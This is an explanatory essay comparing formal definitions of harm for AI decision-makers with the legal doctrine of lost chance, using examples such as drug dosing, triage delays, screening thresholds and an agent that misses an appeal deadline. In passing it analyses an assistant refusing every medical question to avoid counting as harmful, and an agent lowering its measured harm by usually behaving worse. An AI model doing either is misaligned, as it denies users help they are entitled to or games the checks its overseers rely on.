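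A risk-averse assistant subtracts a penalty for variance. It never makes the clever trade, whatever the size of the penalty, and it cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. The trade doesn't change the market's swings, and the variance penalty counts all of them against the assistant, including losses that Alice would have suffered anyway. A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone. The trade makes Alice $10 better off in every state of the market, so its harm is zero. This comparison applies the but-for test, which excludes losses that would have happened regardless.

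However, the harm-averse assistant makes the trade only if λ is about 12 or more. Below that, it too multiplies Alice's stake by 20, because the $1,900 of extra expected return outweighs λ times the expected harm of about $158. Most of the protection therefore depends on the size of λ, which the theory does not specify.

The paper's experiment compares doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with no drug. Richens and colleagues used a statistical model, based on a meta-analysis of randomised trials, that predicts how much a given daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms. The model leaves out side effects, so "harm" here means that a patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with λ = 0 and 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Compared with the 19.3 mg dose, a lower dose could halve the expected harm with a 0.2% loss of average effect, or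 cut it by 90% with a 2% loss.

That looks like a very good trade-off, but it depends on the model's assumption that the unrecorded factors behind a patient's response are the same at every dose, and the trials could not test that assumption.

An agent trained without a causal model, on feedback that penalises suspicious results, can still cause needless harm. Such feedback might, for instance, count a death after a dangerous treatment as worse than other deaths. Richens and colleagues call this kind of objective "factual" because it depends only on what the agent knew, what it did and what followed. They prove that, under mild conditions, for every factual objective there is some change in how outcomes come about that leads the agent to pick an action even though another would do at least as well on average with less harm. Retraining the agent in the new conditions does not fix this.

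In the drug model, a penalty for variance also favours lower doses at first. But if untreated patients start to vary more than treated ones, the penalty favours doses with a smaller expected effect and more harm. The theorem proves that a damaging change always exists, but not that it is likely.

### A second cause that would have been enough

The but-for comparison gives a strange answer when something else was about to cause the same outcome. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a hypothetical military drone that bombs a refugee camp that looks like a rebel camp. Rebels next door were about to attack the camp and kill everyone there. The refugees would have died even if the drone had not fired, so a comparison with not bombing finds no harm.

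Beckers and colleagues replace the but-for test with a test of actual causation, which asks what caused a particular event. An action, rather than some alternative, caused an outcome, rather than a different one, if three conditions hold:

- The action and the outcome both occurred.
- There is some set of other facts such that, if one holds them as they actually were and swaps the action for the alternative, the outcome changes.
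- The description of the action includes nothing superfluous.

If the set of facts in the second condition is empty, the test is the ordinary but-for test. In the drone case, the fact to hold fixed is that the rebels killed nobody, since the refugees were already dead. If we hold that fixed and remove the bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths.

Tort law has a similar exception to the but-for test, for multiple sufficient causes. In the textbook example, two carelessly lit fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, and each person who lit one is liable. The formal test treats the fires slightly differently. Neither passes alone, because removing one while the other still burns would not save the house. The two fires pass together, and each counts as part of a cause.

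Causing a bad result is not yet harm on this definition. The result must also fall below a default utility, d, a level of well-being that serves as the reference. *Quantifying Harm* (2022, expanded in 2026), a companion paper by the same three researchers, turns this into an amount. If the action caused outcome o rather than a better outcome o′, the harm is

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

where u is utility, and one takes the largest value over all the alternatives. In words, harm is the shortfall from the default or from what the agent could have achieved, whichever is lower. Suppose a customary tip on a $100 bill is $20. A diner with only $5 in her wallet who leaves $1 harms the waiter by $4. One with $30 who leaves $20 does no harm, although she could have given more.

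Richens and colleagues object that the causal test classifies too many decisions as harmful. In their example, a soldier is drowning within range of two enemy snipers, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. The second sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had gone in, the first sniper would have shot the soldier instead. But the causal test allows us to hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire. The soldier would then have lived if the officer had gone in, so the officer's decision counts as a cause of the soldier's death, even though no choice open to the officer could have saved him.

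For cases like the drone, Richens and colleagues count only the harm caused through paths the modeller chooses, leaving out, say, the effect of the bomb on what the rebels do next. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller tailor the answer, since nothing in the theory determines which paths to leave out. Richens and colleagues defend leaving this choice to the modeller with two stories that have the same causal structure. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which prevents a second thief from taking $2. In the other, a bystander shoots Bob dead to spare him death by torture. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob but are less sure about the bystander, so no formula based only on causal structure can match both reactions.

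A self-driving car is a more practical example of the same difficulty. Beckers and colleagues describe a car that will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, while its driver needs ten to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have. He is better off than if the car had done nothing. Under the causal test, the car still harmed him, because holding fixed that no collision happened, he would have been unhurt had the car not hit the fence. Their earlier paper defines a stricter category, "strict harm", which also requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse. The driver could still complain of strict harm if an immediate alert would have let him steer clear.

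The causal test is also hard to compute. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action did harm is likely to take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. They expect real models to be small enough for this not to matter. Richens and colleagues doubt this because even their simple drug model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, which no program can list one by one.

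### Comparing people with the same known features

Sarvet and Stensrud need neither response models nor a test of causation. A treatment does interventionist harm when

E[μ(Y¹, 1) | L = l] < E[μ(Y⁰, 0) | L = l]

Y¹ and Y⁰ are the outcomes with and without the treatment, μ is the utility of an outcome under the treatment that led to it, and l is the patient's relevant features. The formula means that patients with these features do worse on average with the treatment than without it. A feature is relevant only if someone measured it beforehand and doctors know whether the treatment helps or hurts patients who have it on average.

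If only survival matters, expected utility is the chance of survival. With the late scan as the treatment and the prompt scan as no treatment, the inequality becomes p1 < p0, and the difference, p0 − p1, is what courts call the lost chance. Sarvet and Stensrud's definition in effect describes the injury that Joseph King wanted courts to recognise.

The formula does not account for fault. Suppose the hospital has one scanner and rightly gives the next slot to a sicker patient. The man with the cough still loses 14 points, so the delay is interventionist harm to him, but the hospital has met its standard of care and his family has no claim. An agent that had to avoid interventionist harm to every patient could not run a queue. Sarvet and Stensrud argue for their definition partly from due care in medicine, but the inequality has no term for a duty or for a good reason to breach one.

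They also suggest that American malpractice law fits their approach despite its "but for" language. On one interpretation of the cases, a doctor is liable only if the bad outcome was certain with the treatment and certain not to occur without it, and an experiment could confirm both. This requirement is far stricter than the preponderance standard, which requires only that the probability of causation be above 50%. An experiment usually cannot determine that probability precisely.

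### Two treatments with the same survival rate

The three definitions give different answers in the earlier example of the milder and harsher treatments. With either treatment, 80 patients in a hundred survive, compared with 50 without treatment, but the harsher one kills the other 20. To calculate the harm, Richens and colleagues assume that three hidden traits determine whether a patient survives. Half of all patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to the milder treatment and 20% are allergic to the harsher one. The traits are independent, so a hundred patients divide as follows.

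| Patients | No treatment | Milder treatment | Harsher treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | live | live | live |
| 10 | live | live | die |
| 24 | die | live | live |
| 6 | die | live | die |
| 16 | die | die | live |
| 4 | die | die | die |
| Survivors | 50 | 80 | 80 |

Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default and count patients as harmed if they die but would have lived untreated. By this definition, the milder treatment harms 0% of patients, and the harsher treatment harms the 10% in the second row, who are robust but allergic.

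Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative and set the default utility at a cure, so each death that a treatment causes is a harm. Out of every 100 patients, the harsher treatment harms the 20 who die after it. Ten of them would have lived untreated, and six would have lived with the milder treatment. The other four would have died whatever the doctor did, but the allergic reaction killed them before the disease could, just as the bomb killed the refugees before the rebels could. The milder treatment harms the 16 whom the harsher one would have saved. Beckers and colleagues don't count the four whom neither treatment could save, because they find no fact to hold fixed that would change the result.

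That last step seems to depend on how one draws the model. Those four patients had no allergic reaction because they never received the harsher drug. If the drug clears the disease even in people who are allergic to it, one could hold "no reaction" fixed and switch the treatment, and they would live. The milder treatment would then also harm 20%, the same as the harsher one. The same problem arises in the case of the officer and the snipers.

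Under the lost-chance measure, neither treatment causes harm. Each raises the chance of survival from 50% to 80%, and switching from one to the other leaves that chance the same.

Each answer has an awkward consequence. It sounds odd to say that the milder treatment harms 16% of those who take it when it never makes anyone worse off, and Richens and colleagues would say it failed to benefit those patients. Beckers and colleagues reply that, if no treatment is the default, a doctor who leaves everyone untreated does no harm even though half the patients die. They add that such a doctor would prefer no treatment to the harsher one. That is true of an agent that only minimises harm, but under the harm-penalised objective no treatment scores 0.5 and the harsher treatment scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent withholds the harsher treatment only if λ is above 3. However, the drug experiment used λ values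 of 10 and 100, and at either value the agent would let 50 patients in 100 die when it could have limited the deaths to 20.

The lost-chance measure cannot explain why doctors would prefer the milder treatment, as Richens and colleagues report they do. A trial could not explain it either, because both treatments have the same survival rates, 50% without treatment and 80% with it, and these rates are compatible with any level of counterfactual harm from 0% to 20%. Anyone who prefers the milder treatment must know something about how the drugs work.

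### The dispute in personalised medicine

Statisticians have disagreed about the same choice in personalised medicine, which uses data to match treatments to patients. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, target the individual's response, meaning how a given person would react both to a treatment and to its denial. Patients then fall into three types: those the treatment saves, those it kills and those for whom it makes no difference. Mueller and Pearl judge a treatment by its probability of benefit, the share it saves, and its probability of harm, the share it kills. Beckers and colleagues read them as favouring treatment only if the probability of benefit exceeds 1 + λ times the probability of harm, which is the harm-penalised objective again.

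In *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023) interpret the rule "do no harm" as giving more weight to a death that the treatment causes than to a death that it prevents. If the weights were equal, only the average effect of the treatment would matter, and a trial can measure that. Because they are unequal, the rule also depends on the probability of harm, which a trial cannot measure, so they look for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. When they applied this to right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure, the recommended policy varied substantially with the weights and with the policy they used for comparison.

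Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the whole approach "dangerously misguided". They would give a patient whichever treatment offers similar people the better chance of recovery. In their example, 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it, so they would treat everyone. Given these data, the probability of harm could be anywhere from 0% to 21%, and the probability of benefit is always 28 points higher. If the treatment killed 21% and saved 49%, an agent with λ above about 1.3 would withhold it, and 28 fewer patients in every hundred would recover.

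Sarvet and Stensrud put the same conclusion more bluntly, writing that if policy-makers adopt counterfactual utilities, "in general, more people will die". They add that nobody could check whether such a policy had worked, because patients never learn their response types.

The arithmetic is right, since no rule that uses the same information can save more people than one that picks the higher chance of survival for each group. The loss is limited, however, because a harm-averse agent never gives up more than λ units of expected utility for each unit of harm it avoids. When two options have the same expected utility, the agent can avoid harm without giving any up. This makes the example of the two treatments very favourable to Richens and colleagues, but the example does not test whether anyone should accept a lower survival rate to reduce harm.

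When the averages differ, Dawid and Senn's argument seems stronger, at least for patients whom nobody can tell apart in advance. Each of their hundred patients would want the treatment, because it raises his chance from 21% to 49%. Withholding it protects people whom no one can identify and who would have asked for the treatment. A heavier weight on harm is easier to defend when the victim is known and gains nothing, as in Beckers and colleagues' example of a hospital that could kill a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. How to define harm to one person is a separate question from whether gains to others can offset it.

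Mueller and Pearl replied that relying only on experiments can miss a dangerous treatment. They imagined a trial in which a drug lowered the death rate among men by 28 percentage points. The trial alone revealed no harm, but when they added records of men who had chosen whether to take the drug, the combined data implied that it would kill at least 21% of men.

*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) shows that the added records contain a feature Mueller and Pearl had overlooked, which is the treatment each man wanted. The drug lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who wanted it and raises the rate by 70 points among those who did not. An ordinary comparison of averages within each group therefore finds the harm and identifies the men at risk. The figures imply that 70% of the men wanted the drug. If each man got his own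 choice, 70% would survive, compared with 49% if all of them took the drug.

Sarvet and Stensrud then prove that, with both kinds of data, the counterfactual and interventionist approaches always agree on whether the data establish any harm. Counterfactual logic is therefore "entirely unnecessary" for that purpose.

The result is a strong answer to Mueller and Pearl's example, which is odd because every man who did not want the drug would have died from taking it, and every man who wanted it would have died without it. But the theorem covers only whether these data can establish that harm exists, not how much harm there is or how to weigh it. Trials of the two treatments would not establish harm from either, so an agent using either approach would report none. The 10% for the harsher treatment comes from assumptions about allergy and robustness, and an agent with good evidence for those assumptions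 would have a reason to use them.

### Fixed outcomes and real chances

The argument over response types is about determinism. Structural causal models are built on the assumption that outcomes are determined, and Lord Hoffmann assumed the same about Malcolm Gregg. Beckers and colleagues also assume it when they test for causation in a fixed setting. Dawid and Senn object that response types make sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine its whole future. Even if that is true, they see no point in reasoning about facts that a doctor cannot observe when choosing a treatment.

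Lord Hoffmann used determinism to deny that Gregg had lost a chance, whereas Richens and colleagues use it to define the harm an action does. These uses are compatible. Lord Hoffmann would make each family prove that its relative was one of the 14 patients in a hundred whom the late scan killed, while an agent choosing a policy for all hundred needs to know only how many patients the late scan would kill.

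Counterfactual harm can still be defined without determinism, though its calculated values may change. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study models in which chance remains even when every hidden factor is fixed. They prove that, without further assumptions, the data place the same limits on the probability of necessity as in deterministic models. Determinism can affect those limits once one adds assumptions to narrow them.

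Watson and Beckers show that if survival were pure chance, with no hidden factors affecting it, we could learn nothing from a patient's death about whether he would have survived under the alternative. The probability that a prompt scan would have saved the man in the routine queue would then be the full 39%, about twice the 19% of the deterministic model in which delay never helps. Real tumours surely lie between these extremes, because a fast-growing cancer lowers the chance of survival whenever the scan takes place. Even at 39%, his family would not meet the preponderance standard.

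## Choosing what the decision is compared with

The figures for the man in the routine queue all use a prompt scan as the baseline. Compared with no scan at all, the late scan may have helped him. A lost chance is p0 − p1, where p0 is the chance of a good outcome under the baseline and p1 is the chance under the actual decision. The same decision can therefore count as a harm or a benefit, depending on which baseline is chosen.

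Suppose a hospital offers lung screening and uses an AI tool to read the scans. The tool gives each scan a suspicion score and flags scans that score above a threshold. As deployed, it finds 70% of people with early cancer. Clinicians would find 60%, and the same tool with a carefully set threshold would find 80%. One patient has a cancer that the tool misses.

| Baseline | Chance of early detection | Change for the patient under the deployed tool |
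|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0% | gained 70 points |
| Clinicians read the scans | 60% | gained 10 points |
| Tool with a careful threshold | 80% | lost 10 points |
| Alarm on every scan | 100% | lost 30 points |

The last row assumes that follow-up tests find every cancer. It would also send every healthy person for those tests.

Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind over brain scans. A system is more accurate overall than people, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that he would probably have lived if a human had made the diagnosis. The hospital argues that using the system is the best policy, so his death can fairly be compared only with other outcomes possible under that policy.

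The family and the hospital can both have their facts right. In the screening example, the tool's 10-point lead over clinicians is an average. The tool misses 30 of every hundred early cancers, and clinicians might have found none of those 30 or all of them. The family is asking about one patient and the hospital about a policy, and they also disagree about the baseline. Beckers and colleagues treat the dispute as a disagreement over the default, and their definition lets whoever applies it choose that default.

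### The same defendant, without the breach

Courts compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had acted carefully. Simons defines background risk accordingly, as the risk the patient would have faced "if the defendant had not acted negligently". The court keeps the hospital, the patient, the tumour and the software the same, and changes only the careless conduct.

If the choice of threshold was careless, the baseline is 80% and the patient lost 10 percentage points. The hospital cannot defend itself by arguing that he would have had no chance without screening, because nobody claims that screening him was careless. His family cannot demand a baseline of 100% either. A court weighs a precaution's benefits against its burdens, so care does not require an alarm on every scan.

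Suppose the hospital had good reasons for its threshold, perhaps because a lower one would have led to many needless biopsies. Then there was no breach, so the baseline is what the hospital actually did, and the lost chance is zero. Even if the patient dies of the cancer, the hospital is not liable, because it made the decision carefully.

The baseline therefore depends on which breach the family can prove. They might argue that a careful hospital would have had a clinician check every scan the tool cleared. If clinicians find 60% of the cancers the tool misses, the same share they find of other cancers, this check would raise detection to 88% and the loss to 18 points. But the family would first have to persuade the court that reasonable care required a second reader.

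A hospital may also have several ways to be careful, just as a disease may have several accepted treatments. If any threshold that found between 76% and 84% of cancers would have been acceptable, the hospital could have met its duty at 76%. Measuring the loss from 76% gives 6 points rather than 14. That seems fair to the hospital, though the family could reply that a careful hospital would have chosen something better than the minimum.

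Sarvet and Stensrud take the idea of due care from the medical ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who hold that the duty not to harm includes a duty not to impose risks of harm. When an outcome is uncertain, a doctor breaches that duty by departing from the standard of due care. But Sarvet and Stensrud's formula compares a treatment with no treatment. If it instead compared the treatment with the one that due care required, it would give the lost chance as a court measures it.

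### When doing nothing is the default

Doing nothing is a natural baseline for judging whether a drug is dangerous, which is why trials often compare drugs with a placebo, but it is a poor baseline for judging people whose job is to act. Beckers and colleagues object that, under this baseline, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. By the same reasoning, a hospital that screens nobody would deprive nobody of a chance, and an AI assistant that refuses every medical question would never count as causing harm.

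Richens and colleagues answer in their appendices that anyone asking whether a decision did harm must specify a default, which need not be inaction. They compare this to asking whether a treatment is effective, which makes sense only once the alternative is specified. If clinical guidelines call for the milder of the two treatments in their example and a doctor gives nothing, the milder treatment is the default, and leaving everyone untreated harms 30 patients in a hundred. If a bystander with no duty of care leaves the same patient untreated, the default is no treatment and the bystander has done no harm, though he may still have behaved badly.

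This answers the objection only by relying on a duty that the formula doesn't include. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no general method for choosing a default. Beckers and colleagues also offer no general method for choosing a default level of well-being.

Both groups discuss a standard example in which Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Bob would have been happier with the clubs, but most people would say that Alice failed to benefit him, not that she harmed him. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, withholding the clubs does harm him. Beckers and colleagues add two more examples. In one, a professional golfer who has bought his caddy new clubs every season stops one year. In the other, a diner leaves no tip, which harms a waiter in the United States but not in much of Europe. A court would help the customer who had paid, but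 probably not the caddy or the waiter. Custom and habit can create expectations that the law does not enforce, so more cases count as harm if the default is what people expect than if it is what the law requires.

The line between harming and failing to help is even less clear for software. Sarvet and Stensrud criticise Ben-Michael and colleagues for assuming that only giving a treatment counts as doing something. Withholding a drug from a patient it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to a patient it would save, yet Ben-Michael and colleagues' rule gives the first more weight. With a drug, there is at least an obvious way to do nothing, but a triage system has to put every referral in some queue, and "routine" is as much an output as "urgent". Without changing the code, its developer could make the delayed cancers look like failures to help by calling the routine queue the default,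 or like harms by calling the urgent queue the default.

### The best option or a level of well-being

A designer might avoid choosing one default action by comparing a decision with every alternative, as Beckers and colleagues do. In the screening example, if early detection is the default level of well-being, the tool harms all 30 patients it misses in every hundred. With a careful threshold it would still harm 20, because an even lower threshold would have caught each of them. This count of harms would be useful to an engineer trying to reduce missed cancers, but a court could not use it to decide who owes damages, because it includes the misses of a careful hospital.

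Richens and colleagues call this approach "too permissive" in the harms it finds. It compares a doctor with someone who knows how each patient will respond to each drug. They accept that this might be the right standard for a doctor who could predict those responses. For ordinary medicines, they would still compare treatment with no treatment.

The result also depends on the default level of well-being. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a patient can take a drug that keeps him stable without curing him, or have surgery that cures most people and kills a few. If the default is full health, the drug does more expected harm than the surgery, provided the risk of death is small. If the default is his stable condition, which he regards as normal after years on the drug, the drug does no harm and the surgery does some. The second default is sensible for a patient who will not risk a tolerable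 life for a cure. But changing the default can change which treatment counts as safer, even if the treatments stay the same, so the patient should have a say in choosing it.

A default level of well-being describes only the person affected, so it can't reflect the different responsibilities of the people around him. In Richens and colleagues' version of the golf story, Eve robs Bob, though she would not have dared if Alice had given him a club to hold. To count the robbery as a harm, the default must be higher than Bob's well-being after the robbery. But Alice helped cause that outcome by keeping the clubs, so by the same default she harmed him too. In another example, Alice steals money from Bob and a sympathetic colleague repays him. If the default is Bob's original wealth, the theft did no harm, because he ends up with as much as he had before.

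A separate default for each actor would deal with the robbery, because Eve had to leave Bob alone and Alice had no obligation to give him anything. But those defaults would only record what each of them owed Bob, which is where a court would start.

### What a doctor takes on

People usually have no legal duty to rescue a stranger, and ordinary negligence law mostly holds them responsible for the risks they create. Once doctors begin to treat a patient, they must also use professional skill against risks they did not create. The man with the cough already had cancer when his referral reached the hospital. Because the hospital had taken on his care, its decision is compared with the 39% chance that proper care would have given him, so failing to help him counts as a loss.

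This undertaking is also one of the main arguments for allowing lost-chance claims only against doctors, since patients consult them to improve their prospects. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of American law, covers lost chance in its volume on medical malpractice. The ALI Adviser's *Torts* lists it with sections on the patient-care relationship and the standard of reasonable medical care.

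A doctor's undertaking to protect a patient's prospects explains why a court compares careless treatment with good treatment instead of none, but not why patients, unlike other claimants, should recover without proving that the carelessness probably changed the outcome. Solicitors undertake to protect their clients' prospects too. English courts compensate clients for chances that their solicitors lost but have refused to do the same for patients, while American courts have mostly allowed patients' claims and shown little interest in extending them to clients. If undertakings explained why courts treat one profession differently, courts in both countries should at least have singled out the same one.

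Simons's comparison with landlords also counts against the undertaking argument, but Simons finds a variant by the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld more promising. Geistfeld argues that a doctor who owes competent treatment to someone already seriously ill cannot consistently use that illness to escape liability for a whole class of patients. As Simons observes, this argument does not cover patients who were not seriously ill before the careless treatment.

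Simons would still refuse partial damages to a tenant whose landlord carelessly failed to prevent an attack, but his reasons have little to do with undertakings. Nobody has reliable figures for how many attacks a better lock prevents, or how many falls a shop causes by overwaxing its floor. The ordinary rule also leaves most careless people at risk of liability. A boat owner who carries no lifesaving equipment might escape liability if a passenger drowns too quickly for a lifebelt to help, but he cannot know in advance that the next passenger will too. A doctor treating patients with poor prospects, however, may know from the start that none of them could prove causation. These reasons support medical claims in many cases, but they would also support claims against a non-medical service with good statistics and the same recurring problem of proof.

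### An AI agent working for a user

A company that offers an AI agent to act for people can be in a position like the doctor's. Suppose a woman asks an agent to appeal a refused insurance claim, and it misses the deadline. Appeals like hers succeed 40% of the time. Competent performance is a better baseline than an agent that does nothing, because the company offered to have the job done, and she relied on that offer and stopped watching the deadline. Measured this way, her chance of success fell by 40 percentage points, while the do-nothing baseline would show no loss. Any legal duty would fall on the company, since the software cannot owe one.

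The same agent might find a message suggesting that a stranger is in danger. Neither the user nor the company has undertaken to protect that stranger, so their legal position is closer to the bystander's. A designer may still want the agent to raise an alarm, since people can have good moral reasons to help even when the law does not require it.

It is often hard to tell what someone has undertaken to do. Contract principles largely determine when a doctor's relationship with a patient begins and ends, but many doctors start dealing with a patient without any clear agreement. Conversations with a chatbot can be just as unclear. A user mentions a cough, and the chatbot asks how long he has had it and whether he smokes, then advises him to wait two weeks. The terms of service may state that none of this is medical care. If such a disclaimer always settled the matter, a company could restore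 the do-nothing baseline for a product that it encouraged people to use as a doctor. A better test seems to be what the company led users to rely on the product for.

Even with a clear undertaking, Simons's reasoning would make recovery for the woman's lost chance of winning her insurance appeal depend on whether the 40% figure was reliable and whether people in her position could ever prove that they would have won. A company that handles thousands of similar appeals might have good figures, but an agent that does a different job for every user might have no similar cases from which to estimate a chance.

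### What a designer can borrow

The legal baseline is harder to manipulate than the alternatives. If a designer measures the screening tool against existing practice, a hospital can make the tool look better by neglecting its clinicians. If their detection rate fell from 60% to 50%, the tool's apparent benefit would double even though it found no more cancers. Similarly, an agent whose harm is measured against its own usual behaviour could reduce that measure by usually behaving worse. A court would ask what care required, and the hospital could not lower that standard by showing that its staff would have been careless anyway. The hospital would also have to give reasons for its threshold that outsiders could examine.

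But the legal baseline is a poor general measure of harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes medication, after which the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. They think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, yet the harm is zero if the prescribed treatment is the default. Richens and colleagues reply that any action does zero harm compared with itself, and that using an action as the default does not imply it was right. To learn what the drug did to the patient, one should compare it with no drug. This reply is correct, and it shows why designers need more than the legal baseline. A court could reject the patient's claim while accepting that the drug injured him. A hospital that recorded only departures from due care would have no record of such reactions and might never look for a safer drug.

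Circularity is also a problem. To decide whether the screening threshold was careless, someone has to estimate how many more cancers a lower threshold would find and how many healthy people it would send for biopsies. Those estimates need a measure of benefit and harm that does not already assume whether the threshold was careless. An agent choosing between options must likewise compare their expected results before anyone can say which option due care required.

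The invented example assumed that a careful threshold would find 80% of cancers, but a new kind of system may have no accepted threshold. A court could compare the tool with the clinicians it replaced and find that the patient gained 10 percentage points, so he has no claim. It could instead ask what threshold a reasonable developer would have chosen after proper testing, and conclude that he lost 10. Tort law gives a court a way to argue about which comparison to use, but the court needs evidence. The hospital or the developer can supply some by recording, before deployment, how many cancers and false alarms each threshold would produce, how clinicians perform on the same scans, and why it chose its threshold.

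## Estimating the chance that was lost

Once a court or a designer has chosen a baseline, someone has to estimate p0 and p1. For the man in the routine queue, they were 39% and 25%. The 19% probability that the delay killed him also depended on the assumption that delay never helps. Without that assumption, the data give only a range for that probability.

Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2018) illustrate the problem with the example of a headache in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*. In a trial, 30% of people recovered within half an hour with aspirin and 12% without it. Ann, who has a headache, needs only these percentages to decide whether to take aspirin. But if she takes it and recovers, she can't tell from them whether the aspirin cured her.

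### From two survival rates to a range

In the triage case, the probability of necessity is the share of deaths after a late scan that a prompt scan would have prevented. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) finds the limits of this quantity by filling in a small table, and the same steps work here. In a table of a hundred patients, h is the number who live only with a prompt scan. The trial gives the totals, and the other entries follow by subtraction.

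| | Live after a late scan | Die after a late scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live after a prompt scan | 39 − h | h | 39 |
| Die after a prompt scan | h − 14 | 75 − h | 61 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

None of these counts can be negative. Since h − 14 cannot fall below zero, h is at least 14, and since 39 − h cannot either, h is at most 39. The delay therefore kills between 14 and 39 patients in every hundred. As a share of the 75 who die after a late scan, that is between 18.7% and 52%. In symbols:

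max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

Dividing everything by the total risk, C, gives the limits on the probability of necessity. The calculation assumes no confounding, which here means that the man resembles the patients in the trial and that his place in the routine queue gives no further information about his chances.

When a decision lowers the chance of a good outcome, the lost chance is the smallest counterfactual harm consistent with the data. The counterfactual harm equals the lost chance under monotonicity, meaning that the decision never helps anyone.

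### What the 50% barrier assumes

The upper limit of 52% is above one half, so the usual claim that a patient like this one can never meet the preponderance standard depends on assuming monotonicity.

A hospital's expert could admit that waiting sometimes helps and still be confident that the probability of necessity is far below 50%. At the upper limit, the delay would have saved all 25 patients who survived it, meaning that every one of them would have died after a prompt scan. The probability passes 50% only if the delay saves at least 24 of those 25. Each patient in a hundred whom the delay saves adds only 1.3 percentage points.

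The gap between the limits varies from case to case. Joseph King's heart patient had a 40% chance of survival, which his doctor's negligence reduced to zero. If nobody survives the negligence, it cannot have saved anyone, so both limits are 40% and no assumption is needed. Malcolm Gregg's expert thought the delay had cut his chance from about 30% to about 10%. If Gregg had died, the probability of necessity would have been between 22% and 33%, so even the upper limit would have failed the ordinary test.

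In *Renzi v. Paredes*, where negligence raised the risk of harm from 42% to 70%, the probability that the negligence caused the harm lies between 40% and 83%. The claim would pass the more-likely-than-not test if the negligence had helped more than seven patients in a hundred. That may still be unlikely for a missed diagnosis, but judging it requires medical evidence beyond these two risks.

### When a harmful decision might also help

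Epidemiologists often call monotonicity the "no prevention" assumption, according to *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000). The assumption is plausible for a late diagnosis, since six more months of growth rarely make a tumour easier to cure. But prompt surgery kills some patients who would have outlived a slow cancer, and occasionally a better drug becomes available during the delay. Such cases would have to be very common to save the family's claim.

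Monotonicity is much less plausible when a doctor or an AI system chooses between two active treatments. In the earlier example, the milder and harsher treatments have the same survival rate. Yet under the traits that Richens and colleagues assumed, 16 of the 20 patients who die after the harsher treatment would have lived with the milder one, so the probability of necessity is 80%. A family could therefore have a strong case on the but-for test even though the choice of treatment did not lower the patient's chance of survival. The family would need evidence about allergies and resistance to make that case, and would still have to prove that the choice was careless.

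A trial alone can refute monotonicity only if the supposedly harmful option produces better average results. Tian and Pearl give a stricter test that also uses records of ordinary practice, where some patients wait and others do not. If delay never helps, the overall death rate in those records must lie between 61%, the rate if every scan were prompt, and 75%, the rate if every scan were late. A rate outside that range would mean that delay sometimes helps or that the trial and the records cover different kinds of patients. But a rate within the range would not show that delay never helps, because many populations in which it helps some people would also have rates in that range.

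### The rule that the risk must double

Courts have often asked whether the relative risk, the total risk divided by the background risk (C/B), exceeds 2. If there is no confounding, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − B/C, so a relative risk above 2 puts it above 50%. Tian and Pearl therefore call the rule a conservative reading of the preponderance standard.

A relative risk below 2 shows only that the lower limit on the probability of causation is below 50%. The true probability may be higher, so it is a mistake to apply the rule in reverse. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg cite a 1989 correction on this point by the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland. In the triage case the relative risk is 0.75/0.61, or 1.23. A court may well be right to reject the family's claim, but its reason should be that delay rarely saves anyone, and an expert should have to testify to that.

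Even when the relative risk is above 2, the rule's reliability depends on the study that produced the figure. Dawid and colleagues discuss benfluorex, a diabetes drug sold in France as Mediator until doctors linked it to damaged heart valves. A study of more than a million diabetic patients put the relative risk of hospital treatment for valve disease at 3.1. If that figure were free of confounding, the drug would have caused at least 68% of such cases among people who took it, but the study adjusted only roughly for other differences between users and non-users. A smaller study compared 27 patients with 54 controls and found an adjusted odds ratio of 17.1. Because it selected patients who were already ill, it could not measure relative risk directly, though an odds ratio is close to the relative risk when a disease is rare.

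In *Damned Causation*, Gentry uses speeding to attack the rule that the risk must double. One review found that a 1% increase in speed raises the chance of a crash by about 2%, so under this rule, Gentry argues, nobody could blame speed for a crash in a 70 mph zone unless the driver was doing 105. This sounds absurd mostly because real crashes leave evidence, such as skid marks and stopping distances, that can show whether the driver would have stopped in time at 70. Where no such evidence exists, the statistics should carry more weight. A driver doing 90 has raised the risk by about 57%, so if speeding never prevents a crash, it causes only about 36% of the crashes at that speed.

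Gentry's more useful proposal is to separate harms that leave such traces from those that do not. For example, an autopsy might show that a tumour was a kind that early surgery nearly always cures. That would change the family's figure far more than a better estimate of the average would.

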